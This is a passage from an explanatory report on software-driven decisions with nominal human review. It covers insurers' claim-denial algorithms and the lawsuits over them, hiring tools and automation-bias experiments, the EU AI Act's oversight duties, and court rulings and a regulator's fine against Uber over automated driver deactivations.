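Several former employees thought nH Predict gave a useful picture of a patient's needs and objected only to its use as a deadline. Even if its predictions are accurate on average, they are doubtful as deadlines because patients who are sicker than average need longer. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, pointed out that past stays also depended on what patients could afford and how much help they had at home. A tool that learns from those stays may repeat those inequalities.

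### Objections inside the companies

Some Cigna executives had doubted that such quick refusals were legal. A former official who helped conceive the system said they sent the idea to the legal department, which approved it. Two former doctors told ProPublica that the system was unfair to patients, and one called it "very frustrating", but the article mentions no formal complaint from either. They spoke anonymously because they feared breaching confidentiality agreements. The reporters also saw the internal scorecard and other corporate documents.

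In 2021, naviHealth employees in at least two states noticed that a physician reviewer kept overturning their recommendations for seriously ill patients, and they complained. Some of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare treats as skilled care. A supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The supervisor told them to keep documenting their cases as well as they could and said some poor decisions were inevitable with so many complicated cases.

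That answer treated the refusals as scattered mistakes, although the employees had reported a pattern. It also conceded that the doctor with the final say might not be reading the notes, which better notes would not have fixed. A senior clinical manager later told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its physicians to read every document in a case. If the company was unaware, the complaints went no further than the employees' supervisors, much as Colleen Taylor's first warnings about Robodebt stayed within her management line.

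STAT's first article, in March 2023, drew on federal records, court filings, confidential company documents and interviews with people in the industry. The second, in July, relied on internal messages and five former employees, who remained anonymous for fear of retaliation. By November, Lynch was willing to give her name. The last article grew out of tips from employees, according to *Denied by AI*, the series' entry in the Online Journalism Awards. The article revealed internal rules that barred frontline staff from approving rehabilitation for most people who already lived in nursing homes. Staff had to refer those requests to physicians, who almost always refused them, according to one current and one former employee. Managers had dropped the rules on 8 November, shortly before federal audits were due to begin. The company disputed the employees' account of the refusals and attributed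 the change to an internal review.

### How the companies answer

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had designed PxDx to speed up payment by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis code. The reviews took place after treatment, so they never stopped anyone from receiving care. When ProPublica asked whether the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, the company said this description was "incorrect".

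In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, Cigna's lawyers wrote that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", and could then approve the refusal. They said the directors could work quickly because the policies already reflected the medical evidence, and that patients received letters that gave the reasons and explained how to appeal. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

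These replies conflict with the former employees' accounts on whether the directors exercised any judgement. The two sides disagree less about what the directors looked at, since the lawyers' list does not include the patient's medical records. A director who compared two codes with a policy would have repeated the software's check. This could have revealed a software error, but not that a patient's history made the test necessary.

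UnitedHealth says nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide that helps families and carers plan, and says medical directors use Medicare's criteria to decide whether to stop payment. It rejected as false the claim that it rewarded employees for using the tool to deny care, and told Healthcare Dive that the resulting lawsuit "has no merit".

The dispute is about how much the software influenced the people who could refuse payment. The company may be right that the software never had that power itself. STAT found that the forecast started the review and set its date. The physicians then received recommendations from case managers who were subject to the 1 per cent target, as STAT noted in a later story reproduced in the AI Incident Database. A physician who read the whole file could still correct for pressure from the target, but the number of refusals reviewed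 this way is not public.

### Why appeals do not give the error rate

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that about 90 per cent of the refusals that patients appealed were overturned, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, identifies the lawsuit as the source of the widely heard claim that nH Predict is wrong 90 per cent of the time.

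Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 claims, and patients appeal against 20 of the refusals and win 18. The reversal rate is 90 per cent. If the appeals were all decided correctly, the insurer made at least 18 mistakes, and as many as 9,998 if the other 9,980 refusals, which nobody has checked, were also wrong. The error rate therefore lies between 0.18 and 99.98 per cent. In general, if patients appeal against a share *a* of refusals and win a share *r* of those appeals, the error rate lies between *ar* and *ar* + (1 − *a*).

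The range narrows as more people appeal. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of those refusals and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals. On the same assumption, between about 10 and 98 per cent of the refusals were wrong. The low end is about 300,000 refusals.

Narrowing the range further would require knowing how people who appeal differ from those who do not. Patients with strong cases and supportive doctors are probably more likely to appeal, in which case the reversal rate overstates the error rate. But illness, cost and confusion also stop people with good cases. A hospital executive told STAT that terminally ill patients can die before their appeals end. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal against a PxDx refusal, and former employees said the company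 knew many would pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble of appealing.

Appeals can also produce the wrong decision. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although he could not easily have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Cigna says its doctors reverse refusals when patients supply new information, so a reversal does not necessarily mean the first decision was unreasonable given the information available at the time.

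The same patient may also appear in the figures several times. Gloria Bent won two appeals against naviHealth's attempts to stop paying for her husband's care after brain surgery. A few days after the second win, the company issued another refusal, and she lost that appeal. Her husband went home with a fever, and hospital doctors treated him for bacterial meningitis. One former case manager said supervisors told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the review could start again. The company said it issued repeated refusals when an obstacle to the patient going home had been removed, or when it disagreed with the outside body that had decided the appeal.

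A better estimate would come from independent clinicians reviewing a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody appealed. The reversal rate is still a good reason to commission such a study. The plaintiffs similarly argue that UnitedHealth should have known from the reversals that the forecasts were inaccurate, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

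When these stories appeared, section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code already required refusals on grounds of medical necessity to be made by a licensed clinician who was competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues. Maryland's law on group health plans requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible. The state's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a director who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply.

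Such laws leave room for argument about what a clinician must do to decide a claim, but newer ones are more specific. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids software from refusing care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician who decides must consider the patient's history and circumstances, and a tool may not base its output solely on group data. An Arizona law, passed in 2025 and effective from July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent judgement. If regulators enforce it, signing refusals in batches would be hard to defend there.

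State law may do little for naviHealth's patients, because federal law overrides much of it for Medicare Advantage. Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions on each patient's circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that insurers may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end payment based on the prediction alone. A clinician must first reassess the patient.

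### The lawsuits

Cigna's customers sued in California in July 2023. The most important ruling so far is Judge Dale Drozd's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). The customers' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the system. Drozd held that the promise could not mean an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

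That ruling concerns what the plans mean. At this stage the judge had to assume that the customers' description of PxDx was true, and he did not decide whether Cigna's doctors only pushed a button. He also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the customers had not identified the terms that entitled them to payment.

Three of the six plaintiffs lost their remaining claims because they could not show that PxDx had handled their cases. A Cigna medical officer said under oath that every PxDx refusal generates a separate letter, and that no such letters existed for these three. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, had received a letter mentioning PxDx in 2016, but said he learned what PxDx was only from ProPublica's article seven years later.

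By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask the court by 29 October to let them represent everyone in the same position, and that written arguments on that request finish in March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

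The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims because federal law overrode them, but he let the families argue that the company broke its contracts, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Humana, another naviHealth client, faces a separate suit.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents that bear on that argument. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers records of whether the company designed nH Predict to replace doctors' judgement, how it evaluated and paid the staff who made recommendations, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. The company does not have to hand over the source code. The order also cites a 2024 report by US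 Senate investigators, who found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing does not prove that the tool caused the increase, since the company could have changed other policies then.

The magistrate judge said the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions was one for later in the case. On 1 September 2026, she allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence and gave the families until 14 October to name their expert witnesses (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). The new defence is the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator (UnitedHealth Group, *Defendants' Motion to Amend*, 2026).

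## Hiring software and the reviewers who follow it

Employers that screen job applicants with software usually leave the final selection to a hiring manager. The manager may read some applications closely and reject others on their scores alone, so a person assesses only some of the applicants. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, found this pattern when it asked employers how they used such tools.

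More than 30 employers spoke voluntarily to the ICO between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires. The ICO published the report on 31 March 2026, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The ICO described the exercise as "not an audit or investigation", and because the employers volunteered, the findings cannot show how common the problem is. Employers who expected criticism had a reason not to take part, so practice elsewhere could be worse.

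### How a score becomes a rejection

The ICO's *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment* explains that recruitment tools score CVs and written answers, predict how likely a candidate is to succeed, and rate performance in games or psychometric tests. The software often produces a "fit" score by analysing the application and any test results for qualities such as adaptability or resourcefulness. The recruiter sets how much each quality counts for the job.

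Suppose the software rates a candidate 50 for adaptability and 90 for resourcefulness. If the recruiter weights adaptability at 60 per cent and resourcefulness at 40, the candidate scores 66. Swapping the weights raises the score to 74. If the tool marks scores of 70 and above in green, the recruiter's choice of weights determines the colour. The software may also have misjudged the answers, but a manager who sees only the colour cannot detect either problem.

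Most employers told the ICO that these tools only supported decisions. They generally required managers to review the scores on a dashboard and select candidates for the next stage by hand, and they considered this meaningful human involvement. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO disagreed because employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. It also frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers' answers. Managers and psychologists often help to configure the scoring, but the ICO does not count this as meaningful involvement because it happens long before anyone decides about a particular candidate.

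In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections, which makes them solely automated decisions. The manager had the authority and information to decide differently, and the only failing was not considering the red candidates properly.

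Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the tool marks 100 green, 300 amber and 600 red. A manager who spends five minutes on each green candidate and on 100 of the amber ones, and two seconds on each red one, finishes in 17 hours, compared with 83 hours if everyone got five minutes. In the shorter process, 200 people get a human decision and the 600 red candidates get an automated one, as do the 200 unread amber candidates if the manager rejects them.

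Reading only the high scorers also means that nobody learns when the tool has wrongly given a good candidate a red score. The manager can discover that a green candidate is unsuitable, and the employer will later see how well the people it hired perform, but neither check covers the red candidates. The employer's records might even show a respectable override rate when every override was a green candidate whom the manager turned down. Refused patients can appeal, but rejected applicants often do not know that software was involved, and the ICO found that employers needed to tell candidates more about it.

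The ICO says employers can either arrange meaningful human involvement in every decision about every candidate, or accept that some decisions are automated and apply the legal safeguards, such as letting candidates contest the result. In its example of the first option, a recruiter goes through all the scores and answers, weighs them against other material such as CVs, and then decides on each candidate. The second option may be better for an employer that has thousands of applicants and no time to review them all this way.

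Some employers knowingly reject applicants automatically. The ICO cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff reported automating rejections entirely. Such surveys probably understate the practice, since most of the employers who spoke to the ICO believed that their managers were making the decisions. Many suppliers had not designed or marketed their tools to make decisions. The supplier expects the employer to judge the candidate, while the manager relies on the supplier's score, which resembles the responsibility gap between programmers and commanders.

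### Would a careful reader catch a faulty score?

An employer could respond by making managers open every file. That would satisfy the ICO only if the managers considered what they read, and it would protect candidates from a faulty tool only if the managers could tell when a score was wrong.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how racial bias in software affects people who use it to screen job applicants. They analysed usable data from 528 participants in the United States, recruited through an online survey platform. Each participant read a job description and five CVs, and chose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, with names and memberships of student or community groups that signalled their race. The researchers checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate's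 CV was written for a different job, partly to disguise the study's purpose.

Participants completed four rounds of four minutes each. This gave them about a minute per qualified candidate, which the researchers chose to match real screening. The first round had no recommendations. In the other three, simulated software gave balanced, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations, in random order. The researchers set the moderate bias by running CVs through three real language models and measuring how often each model preferred white candidates. Some participants saw this preference reversed, with the software favouring the other candidates equally often. Under severe bias, the software recommended both candidates from one racial group and neither from the other.

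Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose either two white men and one other candidate, or one white man and two others. The table gives the estimated percentage of choices with a white majority. The eight high-paid jobs included nurse practitioner and construction manager, and the eight low-paid ones included housekeeper and usher.

| Software's recommendations | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
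|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Other candidates only | 9% | 14% |

For high-paid jobs, moderate bias towards white candidates raised the white-majority share by 26 percentage points compared with no recommendation, and severe bias raised it by 41. With moderate bias, participants favoured each group about as often as the software did. Their choices differed significantly from the software's only when the bias was severe, and then only slightly. The results are less certain for some moderate-bias conditions, especially in low-paid jobs, where two of the four differences from unaided or balanced choices could be due to chance.

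Scepticism about the software gave people limited protection from its bias. When the software was severely biased against white candidates for high-paid jobs, people who rated its recommendations as poor were still about 45 per cent less likely to choose a majority of white candidates than when they chose unaided. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reported that bias fell by 13 per cent when participants began with a test of unconscious associations between race and status. This is weak support for such training because none of the individual comparisons behind the figure was statistically significant.

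Trained recruiters may behave differently. Participants were paid $8.65 whatever they chose, and would not have to work with the person they picked. In 345 of the 2,300 rounds, or 15 per cent, they selected the plainly unqualified candidate. Wilson and colleagues excluded those rounds from the analysis, but there were enough of them to suggest that many participants were reading in a hurry.

When four candidates are equally qualified, as they were in this experiment, following the software's preference is a reasonable way to break the tie. It was not automation bias in the strict sense, because nothing in the CVs contradicted the recommendations. The harm appeared only when the researchers added up hundreds of choices. A conscientious manager who read every word of one moderately biased shortlist could find nothing wrong with it, however much time they had.

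### Professionals who overrode good and bad advice alike

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 for an experiment in which they had money at stake. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

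The researchers had already asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also played a game in which they received a loan, which was tripled, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train software to predict who would be a productive employee or a generous borrower. The "generic" version, whose inputs included gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version left those two inputs out.

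The professionals then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. The human resources professionals earned more if a person they had hired did more sums, and the bankers earned more if a borrower repaid more. The researchers assigned 460 of the professionals to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from the fair software and 477 from the generic version. Those who received advice saw a grade for each applicant and how much each characteristic had contributed to it. The researchers also told users of the generic software that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

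These professionals were much less likely to follow the software than the participants in the American study. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. Most participants would have earned significantly more money by consistently following either version.

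Aversion did not protect the applicants from discrimination. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair software, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic software, they discriminated against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the discriminatory advice, and the generic software influenced them even when they were warned about it.

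A high override rate can therefore be as misleading as a low one. Suppose a share *e* of a tool's recommendations are wrong, and reviewers correct a share *d* of the wrong ones but wrongly override a share *f* of the right ones. Review reduces mistakes only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. If the tool is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong recommendation as to override a right one for review to reduce mistakes.

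Suppose a tool makes 200 recommendations between pairs of candidates and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer who overrides 45 per cent of all the recommendations, regardless of whether they are right, corrects 9 mistakes and creates 81, so 92 of the final decisions are wrong. An auditor checking the log for rubber-stamping might still be reassured, because the reviewer disagreed with the tool almost half the time.

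The difference between the two experiments fits a wider pattern. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in. All four studies that did not find the bias gave experts tasks from their own field, and three other studies with suitable experts and tasks found much weaker evidence of it. Results from online volunteers may exaggerate how readily recruiters would follow a score, though the European professionals' results show that relying less on a score does not guarantee better judgement.

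In follow-up interviews with 13 of those professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They were unwilling to challenge company guidelines because they saw their role as representing their employer. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. They complained that they never learned whether its recommendations or their own decisions had turned out well, and without that feedback a recruiter cannot learn which recommendations to distrust.

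### Judging before seeing the score

Organisations can encourage reviewers to think for themselves by withholding the software's recommendation until they have recorded their own. A recruiter would grade the application, then see the software's score, and then explain any change to the grade. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt the habit of accepting whatever is on the screen.

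The procedure also lets anyone examining the records see how often the software changed a decision. If a recruiter sees the score before deciding and agrees with it, nobody can tell whether the score influenced the decision. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a workplace experiment on an image task, gave this as the reason for recording people's choices before showing them the AI's recommendation.

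The trials were done outside hiring, and their results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, cites earlier evidence that making people commit to a judgement first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in tasks with a single decision. But when researchers tried three forcing methods on psychiatric assessments of the risk of violence, with 373 participants, none reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations. The methods failed most clearly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

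Many hiring tools could explain their recommendations instead, but explanations can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive. *AI Watchdog* recounts five experiments, with 731 people in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. A recruiter can easily check a CV for a missing qualification, but would have to assess the whole application to test a claim that the candidate is insufficiently adaptable.

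Some explanations do better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness made people's parole decisions fairer. However, the experiment measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, and agreeing with a correct recommendation is not bias. A clearer measure would count agreement separately for right and wrong recommendations.

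*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested forcing methods on the plans that AI systems draw up before writing a text. In the trial, 214 people completed writing tasks with an AI's help. The method that directed attention to the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort, but participants thought a method based on "what if" questions was more helpful. An employer that chooses a review screen by asking its recruiters which they prefer could easily pick the less effective one.

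In an experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI-suggested labels, participants were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when fixing it took extra effort, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Participants with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected less. A dashboard that lets the manager reject a red candidate with one click, but requires a written justification to advance one, would discourage the corrections that the review is supposed to produce.

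Asking recruiters to judge candidates before seeing the software's advice would help only if their unaided judgements are good enough, though other factors matter too. Participants in the American experiment chose fairly evenly between the racial groups when they had no advice, so their initial judgements could have counteracted a biased tool. The European professionals already had preferences about gender and nationality, and judging first would have recorded those preferences and perhaps strengthened them.

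Evidence from a working recruitment platform points towards the opposite order. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Bogers, 2026) compared recruiters who searched a CV database by hand, software that matched candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. The combination produced the lists that were fairest between men and women, and it worked when recruiters looked at the software's suggestions before doing their own search. Those recruiters were widening a pool of candidates, which is a different task from checking a score that someone else might use to reject a person. The study analysed existing behaviour on the platform, so it is less conclusive about cause than a randomised trial.

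*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) proposes a trial that would settle the matter. It would compare recruiters who work alone with recruiters who receive a prediction, either on its own or with reasons linked to evidence in the application. Researchers would record how long people took, how often they corrected the tool and how serious the remaining errors were. They would also check whether reviewers deferred to the tool more for some groups of applicants. Until someone runs the trial, judging first is only a promising precaution for hiring. It also loses the employer much of the time that the software was meant to save, because the recruiter has to read every application.

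### Green's objection to oversight rules

Findings of this kind led the American scholar Ben Green to argue against relying on human oversight at all. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee software used by public bodies. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what these policies expect, such as spotting a model's errors and correcting its biases, so the policies make flawed systems look safe. Officials can then adopt software they would otherwise have had to justify, and when it causes harm, they and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

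Green proposes making institutions justify their use of algorithms, rather than letting software run unsupervised. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review that justification and reject it.

The main reply is that bad oversight is a reason to design it better. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of the criticism. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". But they think people can reduce the risks if an organisation explicitly assigns the task, trains the reviewers, gives them time and usable information, and lets them intervene. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less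 severe, and a signature on a form is not evidence of that.

They also divide the work among people in different positions. A recruiter can correct a single output, a developer can look for patterns over weeks and retrain the model, and a compliance officer can enforce the law. This answers part of Green's objection, because the recruiter does not have to spot problems that are visible only across many outputs.

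American regulators test for such patterns with the four-fifths rule, which flags a job when the software recommends one group at less than 80 per cent of the rate for another. If a tool recommends 50 of 100 white applicants and 35 of 100 equally qualified Black applicants, the ratio is 70 per cent, so the rule flags the job even though each of the 65 rejections of Black applicants might look defensible alone. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* reports that researchers applied the rule to applications screened by a real supplier's tool and found substantial racial disparities. They also found that the tool rejected the same people wherever they applied, which no single employer's recruiter could have noticed.

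Pattern-finding can also direct reviewers to the right files. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a method that ranks hiring decisions by how much bias appears to have affected them. Reviewing the top 5 per cent found 55 per cent of the candidates harmed by bias, compared with 6 per cent for a random sample of the same size. The researchers could calculate this because they knew which candidates had been harmed, which an employer would not know. A targeted check also would not make the other 95 per cent of decisions human under the ICO's test, but it would find far more of the people harmed by a biased tool than having a tired manager glance at every decision.

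The two positions are closer than they first appear, since Green wants evidence that oversight works and Gaube and colleagues want to make it effective. They disagree about what should happen in the meantime. Letting employers use a tool while researchers are still learning how to supervise it exposes applicants to harm when supervision fails. But few current hiring systems would probably qualify if employers first had to prove that their reviewers catch errors. The experiments support Green's doubts about whether one person reading one file will notice bias. They do not show that oversight of the whole system is futile, and the successful audits suggest that it can work. An employer could meet much of Green's demand by testing its reviewers on cases with known answers before relying on them.

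### What the EU's AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of software it classes as high-risk, including many recruitment tools. It divides this duty between the provider, usually the company that develops the tool, and the deployer, which in recruitment is usually the employer.

Article 14 governs design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The system must enable those people, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

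- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

Under Article 26, an employer using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). It must also follow the provider's instructions (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). Before using such a system on its own workforce, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives (European Commission, *Article 26*).

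These duties would address several of the failures that the ICO found. An employer would be in breach if a manager had no authority to advance a red candidate, or no training in what the colours mean. The provision on automation bias looks weaker. It requires the provider to make awareness of the bias possible, but the software influenced the European professionals even though they knew it might discriminate. Neither article requires an employer to measure whether its reviewers catch mistakes. When software identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but that rule does not extend to hiring.

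The Act is stricter than UK data protection law, whose rules on automated decisions stop applying once a person is meaningfully involved. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, draft guidelines from the European Commission state that human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final choice. An employer therefore could not avoid the Act's duties for high-risk systems just by having a manager approve the tool's output.

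The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the date for recruitment tools to 2 December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards for complying with the Act were behind schedule. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service has since updated, the standards bodies had published one standard by October 2026, on quality management for AI providers. They were still working on the others.

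Many existing tools will fall outside the new duties even after that date. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before 2 December 2027, the Act will cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes, but a private employer that keeps an older hiring tool largely unchanged may never have to meet the oversight requirements. Article 22 of the GDPR will still restrict any solely automated rejections the tool produces.

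## Drivers and call-centre staff managed by software

Software also assigns tasks to people already in the job, rates their work, sets part of their pay and sometimes suspends them. An OECD survey cited in an opinion article in IPS Journal found that an average of 79 per cent of firms in France, Germany, Italy and Spain use such tools. Workers see the outcome of a decision but rarely how it was made. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola learned more by demanding their own data and, when the companies withheld data, going to court in Amsterdam.

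### How Uber closed accounts

Four drivers challenged Uber's decisions to close their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber had told each of them that the decision was final, but only one message described what the driver had supposedly done. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that software called ERAF first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its operational risk team then made the decision. Under internal protocols, they were to consider facts beyond the software's findings. WageIndicator's *March 2021* adds that both had to agree.

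Formally, this was a stronger safeguard than the single signature Cigna required. The Amsterdam District Court accepted it as meaningful human intervention in March 2021, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers.

Uber had described a procedure but gave the appeal judges little evidence that anyone had followed it in these cases. It did not explain how the reviewers had influenced the decisions. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that the court also found Uber had not made clear the reviewers' qualifications and level of knowledge. The reviewers worked in Kraków and had not contacted the three drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account. The court concluded that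 Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him or her before closing the account. Nobody disputed that the interview took place, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened.

The court held that Uber had failed to prove that its reviewers read the files before approving the other closures. It did not find that the files had gone unread. Placing the burden of proof on Uber matters because only the company has the records, and a driver in London cannot show how long a reviewer in Kraków spent on a file. Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", including meaningful human review.

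An interview is useful evidence of meaningful review, but a manager can hold one after making up their mind, and two careful reviewers might reach a sound decision from trip records alone. Uber could have offered other proof. For example, if its team had cleared 300 of every 1,000 drivers the software flagged and noted the reasons each time, the review would have been much harder to dismiss as symbolic.

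### Asking for the data

The drivers relied mainly on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes solely automated decisions about them, they can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Six Uber drivers and three Ola drivers brought two further cases, decided on the same day, after the companies withheld information. The App Drivers & Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data, supported them.

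The drivers asked Uber how it matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated average ratings. They asked Ola for the "fraud probability score" and earnings profile it kept on each driver. The Court of Appeal largely granted the requests. It treated Uber's pricing as automated decision-making because the software priced every ride and those prices together determined a driver's income.

The companies had objected in 2021 that drivers were misusing the right of access. Uber said the drivers wanted to build a shared database to strengthen their evidence and bargaining power. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, the district court answered that people do not, in principle, have to justify a request for their data. This meant a union could collect many drivers' records and look for patterns.

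The Court of Appeal held, however, that the right to an explanation covers only decisions that are solely automated. A driver may therefore have to show that no person really made the decision before learning how the software reached its result. The interviewed driver's request for that information failed. Metikoš (2023) argues in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch legal commentary on the three rulings, that the GDPR's wording allows a broader reading and that Austria's data protection authority adopted one in 2020.

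Where the right did apply, the companies had to disclose the factors the software considered and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. After further litigation, the district court found in October 2023 that Uber had not given two drivers the required information and owed €584,000 in penalties, rising by €4,000 a day. The drivers' union ADCU reported in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* that Uber had supplied only more detail about the human review that the appeal judges had already discounted.

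Access requests also contributed to a much larger penalty. The Swiss group PersonalData.IO helped French drivers seek data about the decisions affecting them, and in 2020 a human rights association complained to the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The case passed to the Dutch regulator because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that, without human intervention, Uber's system had temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings.

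Uber plans to appeal the fine. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions, which also stop drivers from earning.

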